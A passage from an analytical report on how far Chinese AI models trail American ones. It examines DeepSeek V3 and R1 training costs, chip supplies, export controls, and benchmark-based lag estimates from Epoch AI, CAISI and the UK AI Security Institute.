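| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The table excludes V3's training, which R1 depended on. With V3, the total is about 2.9 million hours, or $5.9 million, and the reasoning stages account for only 5% of it. The table also excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on A100s with a 30-billion-parameter model.

Epoch AI probably overestimates R1's compute slightly. It lists R1 at 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 6 × 10²³ more than V3. At the average speed of V3's run, these 147,000 hours would add only about 2 × 10²³. Using that figure instead would lower R1's total by about 10%.

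R1 scores 2.8 points higher than V3 on the ECI. If a tenfold increase in compute is worth roughly 9 points, as estimated earlier, 5% more compute would add only 0.2. The two models' confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the gain could be measurement error. If it is real, most of it must come from the training method and from the extra compute that R1 uses when it answers.

### What the published costs leave out

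DeepSeek states in its technical report that the $5.576 million figure for V3 excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) compares this work to chemistry, in which researchers try many mixtures and throw most of them away. CSIS quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who argues that counting only the final run is a very poor way to estimate a project's cost, though it helps show how efficiently a developer trains.

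Neither DeepSeek's papers nor outside estimates show how much it spent on experiments. Using V3's 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 an hour each would cost $36 million, more than six times the published figure. V3's last training stage also used reasoning examples from an early R1 model, and the cost table doesn't list that model's training separately.

Salaries are missing too. The R1 paper credits almost 200 people, many of whom also worked on other projects. If each cost the company $100,000 a year, together they would cost nearly $20 million a year.

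The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. Its parent company, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, had been buying chips for years to develop trading strategies. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that by mid-2022 High-Flyer had more than 10,000 A100s and had spent over 1.2 billion yuan, then about $180 million, on two data centres. The chip count is fairly well supported, since RAND also describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s bought before the export controls, and DeepSeek confirms in its R1 paper that it used A100s.

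SemiAnalysis gave a much larger figure in early 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer together held about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips (10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s) and 10,000 A100s, and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. These figures are much less certain, because they come from anonymous industry sources and CSIS reports no confirmation from DeepSeek.

The 50,000 Hopper chips would equal only about 24,500 H100s, because the H20s among them each have 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. V3's training run used around 8% of that capacity. If DeepSeek could have run all of these chips together for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, it could have trained a model with about 25 times V3's training compute. But it also needed chips for experiments and for serving users, and it may have acquired some of them after V3's training.

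The $1.63 billion is about 290 times V3's published cost, but it overstates what V3 cost, because the servers last for several years and the companies use them for many models, for customers and possibly for trading. V3's cost lies somewhere between the two figures, depending on how much of the hardware's life and the company's research one assigns to it.

The most sensitive part of the SemiAnalysis estimate is the 10,000 H100s, which were never legal to sell to China. CSIS points out that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide them, and some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on H100s. DeepSeek reports in its papers that it used H800s for both models. Its elaborate work on overlapping computation and data transfer supports that account for V3, because such work is most valuable on chips with slow links. This evidence does not rule out H100s elsewhere in the company.

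### Whether V3 was unusually efficient

CSIS and RAND both concluded that V3's efficiency was in line with the long-run trend in AI development. That claim can be tested with Epoch AI's data on compute and capability, but the result depends heavily on which earlier model V3 is compared with.

The test divides the earlier model's training compute by V3's and converts the ratio into a yearly rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 6.2 times as much as V3. The updated V3 listed by Epoch AI came out 2.03 years later, in March 2025, so the compute needed fell by a factor of at least 6.2^(1/2.03), or about 2.5, per year. This is a minimum because V3 is also the better model, with an ECI score of 136.5 to GPT-4's 125.8.

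A comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, implies much faster improvement. Its estimated compute is similar to GPT-4's, at 7.9 times V3's, but it came out only nine months before the updated V3, which implies an improvement of at least 15-fold a year. The table adds two other models whose compute Epoch AI knows with more confidence. Each rate is a minimum, since V3 has a higher ECI score than all four models.

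| Earlier model | Confidence in its compute | Compute relative to V3 | ECI | Yearly gain to March 2025 | Yearly gain to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Likely | 6.2 | 125.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | Speculative | 7.9 | 130.0 | 15 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Confident | 11 | 127.8 | 37 | 285 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (September 2024) | Confident | 2.3 | 129.3 | 5 | 22 |

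The last two columns differ because V3 has two possible dates. DeepSeek released the original model in December 2024 and an update in March 2025, but Epoch AI gives both the same score. March is the safer choice because the December version may have been less capable. Moving the date by three months hardly affects the comparison with GPT-4, but it more than triples the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

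For the same reason, errors in compute estimates matter more over short periods. Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet speculative. If the true amount were half as large, the minimum rate would fall from 15-fold a year to 6-fold. Halving GPT-4's compute would lower its rate only from 2.5-fold to 1.7-fold.

Models released close together also differ for reasons unrelated to the date, as Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Llama 3.1 405B produces the highest rate in the table partly because it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, although mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of their parameters for each token, already existed. Two months later, Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B, which has a higher ECI score and used about a fifth of the compute. Most of the 37-fold yearly rate therefore reflects how much compute Meta used rather than how fast methods were improving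 when DeepSeek trained V3.

V3 also seems to have been better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at some tasks and worse at others. Guo and colleagues tested the original V3 against the October 2024 version of Claude. V3 solved 39% of the AIME problems, compared with Claude's 16%, but it fixed only 42% of a set of real software faults, compared with Claude's 51%. A developer interested mainly in software would not accept that DeepSeek had matched Claude with an eighth of the compute.

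The comparison with GPT-4 is the best of the four for estimating a rate of progress, because two years is long enough to reduce the effect of any one company's choices. But its figure of 2.5-fold a year doesn't count V3's lead of almost 11 ECI points. At 9 points per factor of ten in compute, that lead is equivalent to about 16 times as much compute. Including it brings the total efficiency gain to nearly 100-fold in two years, or between 9- and 10-fold a year. The three Llama generations give a range of 7 to 11 points per factor of ten, which puts the gain between 7- and 14-fold a year.

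That is close to Epoch AI's best guess that methods across all stages of training improve tenfold a year, so V3 looks like an efficient model that fits an already fast trend. The agreement is only modest evidence, because both figures rely on similar data. The same adjustment for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 140-fold a year. At that pace, developers could match a two-year-old model with less than a ten-thousandth of its compute, and nothing else in Epoch AI's data suggests they can.

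Microsoft's Phi-4, an American model released two weeks before V3, supports the same conclusion. It took 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and scores 130.8, almost 6 points below V3. By the 9-point conversion, a model as efficient as Phi-4 would need 4.4 times Phi-4's compute to match V3. V3 used 3.7 times as much, so the two were about equally efficient. But Phi-4's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 119 to 133, and small models may do better on benchmarks than in general use.

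V3 may also have benefited indirectly from OpenAI's compute. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though they say that DeepSeek did not add these deliberately. V3 could have learned from these answers, and its 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP do not include the compute OpenAI used to train the models that wrote them. GPT-4's training data can have contained few such answers, because GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT. Part of V3's apparent gain over GPT-4 may therefore come from better web data, written by stronger models, but there is no good estimate of how much.

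## What DeepSeek's releases implied for estimates of the lag

In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 was one to four months behind OpenAI's public reasoning models. Some commentators concluded that chip restrictions had become pointless, while others replied that the restrictions had not yet had time to work. These conclusions imply revising different parts of the lag formula: the compute ratio R, the rate at which methods improve, the diffusion delay, or the assumption that effective compute determines capability.

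### R1's lag behind OpenAI

Epoch AI gives R1, released on 20 January 2025, an ECI score of 139.3. On the same index, o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, set a record of 136.6 on 12 September 2024, and OpenAI's o1 raised it to 142.7 on 17 December. R1 therefore beat the record set just over four months earlier but not the one set five weeks earlier. If the record had risen at a constant rate between September and December, it would have reached R1's score in late October, which gives a lag of just under three months.

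R1's score comes from an earlier edition of the index than the scores for o1-mini and o1. In the later edition, o3 scores 0.3 points higher and an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 0.6 points higher. A similar correction would shorten R1's lag by less than two weeks. Measurement error has a larger effect, since R1's confidence interval of 136.9 to 141.2 gives a lag of two to four months on the straight line.

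Release dates also don't show how far unreleased work has progressed. OpenAI announced o3 a month before R1 came out, and the version it released in April 2025 scores 7 points higher than R1. Heim and Huang, who study AI policy, warned that public benchmarks give an incomplete comparison because leading American companies keep their best capabilities private. But DeepSeek had also been further along than its release date suggests. Sheehan and Winter-Levy (2025) wrote in *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* that DeepSeek finished an initial version of R1 only a couple of months after OpenAI's September release.

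### Whether efficiency makes chip limits ineffective

The argument that better software defeats chip controls predates V3 and R1. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) made it in *Whack-a-Chip* about Hunyuan-Large, which the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent wrote in the model's documentation that it had used H20s, which were then legal to sell to China. The researchers also examined the training code, which relied on Nvidia's communication software and on a way of linking chips that Nvidia restricts to its data-centre products. This ruled out AMD's chips and consumer graphics cards but not Nvidia's A100 or H100, so the evidence for H20s is Tencent's own statement.

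Gupta and colleagues concluded that efficiency gains had eroded the advantage the controls were meant to protect. But several of the efficiency tools they list came from American companies. Google developed the 16-bit number format that Tencent used, and Microsoft developed the program that divided the model among chips. A tool that both countries have raises the effective compute of both and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Tencent's use of these tools is therefore evidence that they spread to China quickly, not that China's compute deficit shrank.

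They also put the H20 at three-quarters of an H100's performance, although its rated arithmetic speed is only 15% of the H100's. DeepSeek completed V3's initial training in 54 days on 2,048 H800s. The same number of H20s, running at the same share of their rated speed, would have needed about a year. To finish in 54 days, DeepSeek would have needed 13,700 H20s, fewer than half of the 30,000 that SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek and its parent company had. Limiting the speed of each chip makes training more expensive, but it doesn't limit what a company can train if the company can buy enough of the slower chips.

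After R1, some commentators argued that the controls had helped China. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress because engineers were learning to use limited compute more efficiently. CSIS quotes the law professor Angela Zhang, who called China's efficiency gains a direct response to the restrictions. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* was more moderate, arguing that the controls would limit how widely China could offer AI services but could not stop innovation.

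A shortage helps the follower overall only if it produces better methods faster than it removes compute. Suppose the controls double the compute ratio. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold, as in the earlier calculations, the doubling adds three months to the lag. To cancel that, the shortage would have to lead Chinese researchers to a twofold efficiency gain they would not otherwise have found, and American companies would have to fail to adopt it. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, and CSIS reported within weeks that American companies were already adapting them.

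CSIS adds that leading companies in both countries had strong financial reasons to improve efficiency before the controls existed. It also argues that the controls increased American compute, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand and a chip withheld from China went to another customer, usually in the United States. RAND objects more simply that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the industry. These arguments make it unlikely that the shortage reduced China's lag. Scarcity did affect what DeepSeek worked on, since its methods for coping with slow links between chips were plainly a response to the H800.

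The comparison between R1 and Grok 3 is a good reason not to infer capability from training compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3, which came out a month after R1 and scores 138.7. R1 scores slightly higher with 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost 90 times less. This seems to offer some support for the idea that effective compute no longer determines capability, but effective compute includes the efficiency of the methods, and Grok 3 was unusually inefficient. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat it in the same month with about a tenth of the compute. The comparison gives no reason to think that DeepSeek would have gained nothing from more chips.

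### Chips bought before the rules tightened

Heim and Huang argued that V3 and R1 came too early to be a test of the controls. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which for its purposes performed much like the H100s available in the United States. Sheehan and Winter-Levy wrote that DeepSeek had acquired most of its training chips while it was still legal to sell them to China. Like Heim and Huang, they held that serious restrictions began only in October 2023.

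The year's delay came partly from how Nvidia makes chips. According to CSIS, American officials expected the October 2022 rules to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, because they thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement for the banned chips. They didn't realise that Nvidia's chips contain electrical fuses for switching off faulty parts. Nvidia turned finished A100s into A800s by blowing fuses to slow their links, and it made the H800 with only minor redesign. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022 but didn't change the rules until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over those twelve months exceeded $9 billion, although some of that was for other kinds of chip.

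This argument concerns R. In January 2025 Chinese companies were still using data centres with tens of thousands of chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the difference to matter once Chinese companies had to expand or replace their chips, or once a leading model needed 100,000 chips to train. Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) made a similar prediction, noting that a new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver, and that Nvidia had only recently begun shipping the generation after the H100.

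Heim and Huang also explained why more efficient training need not help the follower catch up. A more efficient method has an "access effect", which lets a small developer reach an existing capability, and a "performance effect", which lets a large developer build something better. If the leader has 80 units of compute and the follower has 10, and both adopt a method that doubles efficiency, the follower can train a model that used to need 20 units and the leader can train one that used to need 160. The follower may now match an impressive older model, but the lag hasn't changed because the leader still has eight times as much compute.

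Heim and Huang's prediction that the controls will work later can be tested, at least roughly, because they attached conditions to it. Without conditions, supporters could explain any short lag by saying that it is still too early. If, as IFP found, each generation of chips is useful for training leading models for about four years, DeepSeek's H800s would have remained useful until about the end of 2026. Before then, the controls could lengthen the lag only if American companies added new chips much faster than Chinese companies did.

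Some evidence of a shortage had already appeared in early 2025, though it concerned serving users. DeepSeek had widespread outages after R1's release and temporarily stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS considers a lack of chips much more likely. Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to run models for users. The lag formula leaves out this use, even though the same chips can generate training data for the next model. A company that has to choose between customers and research may therefore fall further behind in both.

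### An expected point on the cost curve

Nine days after R1's release, Amodei's essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* called V3 an "expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He wrote that it came close to the performance of American models "7-10 months older" and was cheaper to train, though by far less than people had suggested.

Amodei's figure of 7 to 10 months is the gap between the two models' training dates. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. By release dates, V3 was six months behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Neither figure measures the full capability lag, since Amodei thought V3 was still the weaker model, especially at practical programming.

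Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the end of 2024. He judged V3 to be worse by the equivalent of a twofold difference in cost, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost about eight times less than Sonnet. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3's published cost of $5.6 million was about five times lower, a smaller saving than the eightfold one his trend implies.

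The factor of two is Amodei's judgement about a competitor's model, and his conclusion depends on it. If V3 was as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his trend would predict a cost three to four times lower, and V3 cost even less than that. Epoch AI scores the March 2025 update of V3 higher than either version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though it has no score for the original V3. Amodei also had a policy interest in the answer, because he had called for stronger export controls a few weeks before R1 was released. V3 still looks close to trend on the evidence from GPT-4, which is less sensitive to the choice of model.

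Amodei's argument leaves the formula's rate of algorithmic progress about the same. Using his fourfold improvement instead of threefold shortens the lag for a tenfold compute ratio from ten months to nine, if methods spread immediately. His essay mainly affects the compute ratio. He repeated the unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and guessed that major American AI companies had two to three times as many. Under the same assumption about how methods spread, that ratio implies a lag of three to five months, well below the 7 to 10 months he estimated for V3.

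Converting the chips into H100-equivalents removes most of the mismatch. DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. If each American company had 100,000 to 150,000 H100s, it had about 4 to 6 times as much compute as DeepSeek. The calculated lag is then six to eight months if methods spread immediately, or nine to ten if they took six months to spread. These chip counts are uncertain, but they suggest that V3 was about as capable as expected for a company with DeepSeek's resources.

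### Liang Wenfeng on chips and efficiency

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, still saw the shortage of chips as a problem for his company despite its efficiency. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that money had never been a problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He was answering a question about fundraising, so he was comparing chips only with money, though supporters of the export controls often quote the remark as proof that the controls were working. Elsewhere in the interview he said that what Chinese companies lacked for innovation was confidence and knowledge of how to organise talented people.

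Liang also thought that China's best model designs and training techniques needed twice as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He thought Chinese developers might need twice as much training data too, which would double the compute again, to four times as much.

In ChinaTalk's translation, Liang was comparing methods and data, not chips, when he gave this figure. Heim and Huang nevertheless call it a compute disadvantage, and CSIS attributes it to using H800s instead of H100s. The distinction matters because researchers can close a gap in methods by learning better ones, without buying more chips.

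At the usual growth rates, a fourfold disadvantage in efficiency adds six months to the lag, in addition to the lag caused by the chip shortage. The same disadvantage implies that Chinese methods were about 15 months behind the leader's if the leader's methods improve threefold a year, or about seven months behind if they improve tenfold. Liang said that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps, and V3 suggests that it had largely done so within six months. A company in that position could cut its lag by half a year without obtaining more chips. It could do so only once, because after its methods match the leader's, reducing the lag further requires more compute or better methods than the leader has.

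Liang seems to have put even more weight on compute two years later. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* describes minutes, seen by the business news service Yicai, of an investor meeting in mid-2026. According to the minutes, Liang attributed all the differences in talent, models and applications to differences in computing resources. He said DeepSeek had about a twentieth of the leading American companies' computing power and was 12 to 18 months behind them, and he hoped to reduce the lag to three to six months.

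Liang's figures fit the formula well. A ratio of 20 gives a lag of 13 months if methods spread immediately and 16 months if they take half a year. To get within three to six months, DeepSeek would need either to reduce the ratio to between 2 and 4 with equally good methods, or to have methods five to ten times as efficient as the leaders'. Neither DeepSeek nor Liang has confirmed the minutes, and a founder talking to investors has a reason to present money and chips as the only obstacles.

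The minutes also cast doubt on the chip counts from early 2025. They put DeepSeek's computing resources at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. Before then, DeepSeek would have had fewer than 10,000, far below the SemiAnalysis estimate, although that estimate also included chips held by DeepSeek's parent company. An American company with 100,000 to 150,000 H100s would have had at least 10 to 15 times as many, which the formula converts to a lag of at least 10 to 12 months. If the minutes are right, V3 and R1 were closer to the leading models than the formula predicts.

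### Why R1 could follow o1 so quickly

V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, and DeepSeek's chip supply can hardly have changed in between. Yet V3 was 7 to 10 months behind by Amodei's estimate, while R1 was only 1 to 4 months behind o1 and its predecessors. Amodei's explanation is that reasoning models depended on a new kind of training that still used very little compute.

DeepSeek needed only 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into R1. OpenAI and other developers were also spending little on this kind of reinforcement learning, and Amodei wrote that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute can easily match the leader's spending on something so small. R is then 1 for the new stage of training, whatever the ratio of the two companies' total compute, and the follower's lag is roughly the time it takes to work out the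 method and run the training.

That changes as the leader uses more compute. Suppose the leader has 1,000 units of compute and the follower has 100, and neither can devote more than a fifth of its compute to reinforcement learning.

| Leader's reinforcement learning | Follower's reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 20 | 5 |
| 200 | 20 | 10 |

If the leader increases its reinforcement learning compute tenfold every six months, the follower can match it for about eight months. After that, the ratio of the leader's reinforcement learning compute to the follower's rises towards the ratio of their total compute, and the lag grows with it. Amodei called the early period a "crossover point", when several companies could temporarily produce good reasoning models, and he expected it to end quickly.

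DeepSeek had some room to scale up R1's reasoning stages, whose compute could have grown 19-fold before they took as many chip-hours as V3. Its H20s may also have helped, because a model generates many answers during reinforcement learning, and Heim and Huang note that memory limits this work more than arithmetic does. If an H20 is about as good as an H100 at generating text, the reported 50,000 chips were equivalent to up to 50,000 H100s for this purpose, twice as many as their arithmetic performance implies. That would halve the compute ratio for the part of training that was growing fastest.

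But reinforcement learning builds on the earlier stages of training, so Amodei's argument applies only to companies that already have a strong pretrained model, as DeepSeek did with V3. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a larger and better base model also increases the gains from reasoning. If so, the leader's advantage in pretraining will carry over into reinforcement learning, even while its rival spends the same amount on that stage.

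DeepSeek's next releases fit the expectation that its short lag would not last. The May 2025 update of R1 scores 141.8, still slightly below o1, which was by then five months old. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 144.6, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March and OpenAI's o4-mini from April. That puts DeepSeek about eight months behind, though the estimate is uncertain because V3.2's confidence interval is more than 6 points wide. A shortage of compute is a plausible cause of the lag, but DeepSeek also lost time when it tried and failed to train a model on Huawei's chips.

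### One company and a country's lag

The Foundation for American Innovation called DeepSeek "a single data point" and argued that the controls aim to limit China's total compute, not to prevent any one company from building a good model. But China's capability lag is the lag of its best model, so R1 alone could determine it in January 2025. R1 could not show whether the lag would stay that short.

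V3 and R1 are also not independent evidence. DeepSeek built R1 from V3, with the same staff and presumably many of the same chips. If V3 was good partly because of a lucky choice of design or data, R1 benefited from the same choice. R1 also became famous because it was so close to the leading models, which makes it a poor guide to the usual lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

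Other Chinese companies provide better evidence about the country as a whole. According to CSIS, three of them announced models in the weeks around R1's release that they claimed could match or surpass o1 on important benchmarks. Companies choose the benchmarks they publish, so these claims deserve some scepticism. Still, if all three, like DeepSeek, had a working version of OpenAI's new method after four months, that would suggest the diffusion delay was short across China.

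In July 2025 Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B that scores 145.3, slightly above o4-mini, which OpenAI had released just over three months earlier. China as a whole was not falling behind at the time, although DeepSeek was, so using DeepSeek to measure the whole country would have made China look further behind in late 2025 than it was.

DeepSeek's experience is also a poor basis for converting a national compute ratio into months of lag. The relevant ratio is between DeepSeek's training compute and OpenAI's, and OpenAI didn't disclose how much it used for o1.

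### Early predictions and later releases

In January 2025, Amodei put the difference in chips between leading companies at two to three times and correctly predicted that it would grow. IFP has since estimated a ratio of 16 between the top American labs and Chinese labs, and Liang's reported figure was 20. Part of the increase comes from comparing chips of different speeds, but the ratio has still roughly tripled from a corrected starting figure of 4 to 6. By the formula, this should add about five months to the lag.

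His expectation about China's total supply was less accurate. He wrote that well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips, and that a million would be physically difficult to smuggle. By ChinaTalk's count, Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimated range for smuggled chips alone extends well past a million. But no single Chinese company is known to have close to a million.

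Good reasoning models also did not become exclusive to a few rich companies, at least not within a year. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ for its July model. Both figures are close to R1's, yet the two models score almost 6 points higher than R1. If these estimates include most of the compute the companies spent on reinforcement learning, nearly all of the improvement must have come from methods. They may not, since companies disclose little about that stage.

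Sheehan suggested in January 2025 that the test would be whether DeepSeek could match o3. DeepSeek had not quite matched it by December 2025, when it released V3.2, which scored slightly below o3, though the difference is within the margin of error. The first Chinese model to pass o3 was apparently Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. That was nine months after OpenAI released o3 and 13 months after OpenAI announced it, a much longer gap than the one between o1 and R1.

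Winter-Levy had expected the gap to reopen as American companies installed newer chips. It did for DeepSeek, but there is no clear sign that it did for China as a whole. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, a group in which Chinese companies were prominent, trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months. The chip deficit had grown much as defenders of export controls predicted, but without the longer national lag they expected it to cause.

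## The lag measured on benchmarks

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2025 and 2026 have trailed the best American ones by four to eight months, and the lag has shown no lasting trend. Estimates for a single model vary far more. For Kimi K3, they range from a couple of weeks to 11 months, depending on which tests analysts use and how they convert score differences into time.

### How the ECI puts models on one scale

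A benchmark stops being useful once every good model does well on it, so researchers keep writing harder ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark is a product of its era.

The ECI links the eras through models that took both old and new tests. Suppose an old model took an easy test and a medium one, while a new model took the medium test and a hard one. Their scores on the medium test show how far apart the two models are. Given that distance, their other scores show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. Epoch AI's fitting procedure does this for more than 100 models at once. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

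The same gap on this scale can produce a large or small difference in benchmark scores, depending on the benchmark's difficulty. The table shows this for two models nine points apart on the scale, using the formula from the start of the report and an invented slope of 0.2.

| Benchmark's difficulty | Model at 154 | Model at 145 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 145 | 86% | 50% | 36 points |
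| 165 | 10% | 2% | 8 points |

*US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The scores come from LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek's model got 81.1 and Anthropic's best got 83.4. This trend may overstate how much China has caught up, because the percentage gap shrinks as both countries' models near the top of a test, even if the lag in months stays the same. Neither model is at 100, so some of the narrowing may be real. Converting the 3% gap into months requires knowing when an American model first scored 81.1.

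### Turning points into months

In late 2025 Epoch AI scored Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 154.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points. If the leader gains about 15 points a year, it takes 8.7 / 15 = 0.58 years, or seven months, to gain 8.7 points. At the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has since measured, it takes seven and a half months.

Release dates give the same result. The first American model to score above Qwen3-Max was OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April 2025, seven months before Gemini 3 Pro. When Alibaba released Qwen3-Max in September, the lag was only a little over five months. It grew by two months because no Chinese company released a better model before Gemini 3 Pro came out.

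Qwen3-Max's score is very uncertain, with an interval from 139.8 to 153.2, which is consistent with any lag from under a month to 11 months. Two other Chinese models scored within 0.3 points of it and have narrower intervals. Using the interval for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking (142.8 to 147.0) gives a lag of six to nine months.

The average lag since 2023 is also seven months by Epoch AI's estimate, with a range of four to 14. The longest lags probably date from the period after GPT-4's release. On Epoch AI's later scores, DeepSeek-V2, the best Chinese model of May 2024, was still slightly below GPT-4, which was almost 14 months old. The American record had risen by less than two points in that time, so a small deficit in score meant a long lag. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4o, which was four months old.

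### Tests by the American and British governments

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models under a mandate from President Trump's AI Action Plan. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI (2026) used the same kind of formula as the ECI, but applied it to individual questions instead of whole benchmarks and gave every question the same slope. It fitted the formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It gave the five fields equal weight, then drew trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models.

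On CAISI's scale, each 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight and a half months old.

DeepSeek's own results suggest a much shorter lag than CAISI's scores do. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both released roughly two months earlier.

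| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

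V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 on the science and mathematics tests but trails it by 14 to 17 points on the other three. This may be because DeepSeek trained its model towards well-known public tests, or because the science and mathematics tests have become too easy to separate the models, since all three models score at least 90% on them. CAISI's results don't show which matters more, but either would make DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks understate the lag.

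CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China, so it is fair to question its neutrality. However, it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science test to check that it was running the model properly. Epoch AI independently scored V4 Pro at 149.2, just below GPT-5, which agrees with CAISI's result.

But V4 Pro may not have been China's best model. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but V4 Pro scored almost two points lower on the ECI than Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier. By that score, Kimi K2.6 was five to six months behind. The two models' intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain. CAISI's trend lines still put China as a whole about eight months behind, a slightly longer lag than most estimates based on the ECI.

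CAISI found a shorter lag for GLM-5.2, which Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) released in June 2026. It judged the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, which would have put it at most two months behind.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published estimates for cyber tasks only. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the institute found recent open-weight models performing like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The two open-weight models it named, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are both Chinese.

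The institute used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2 scored closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, and V4 Pro scored between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. On these, according to scaling01, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Most benchmarks leave out long tasks because they are expensive to run, so a lag measured mainly on short tasks may be too small.

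Epoch AI also has a cyber version of its index. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the newer GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. The British and Epoch AI figures come from different tests, so the longer lag for the newer model doesn't mean that China fell further behind. The Epoch AI figure measures cyber capability, although Tom's Hardware presented it as a measure of general capability.

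### Kimi K3 by different measures

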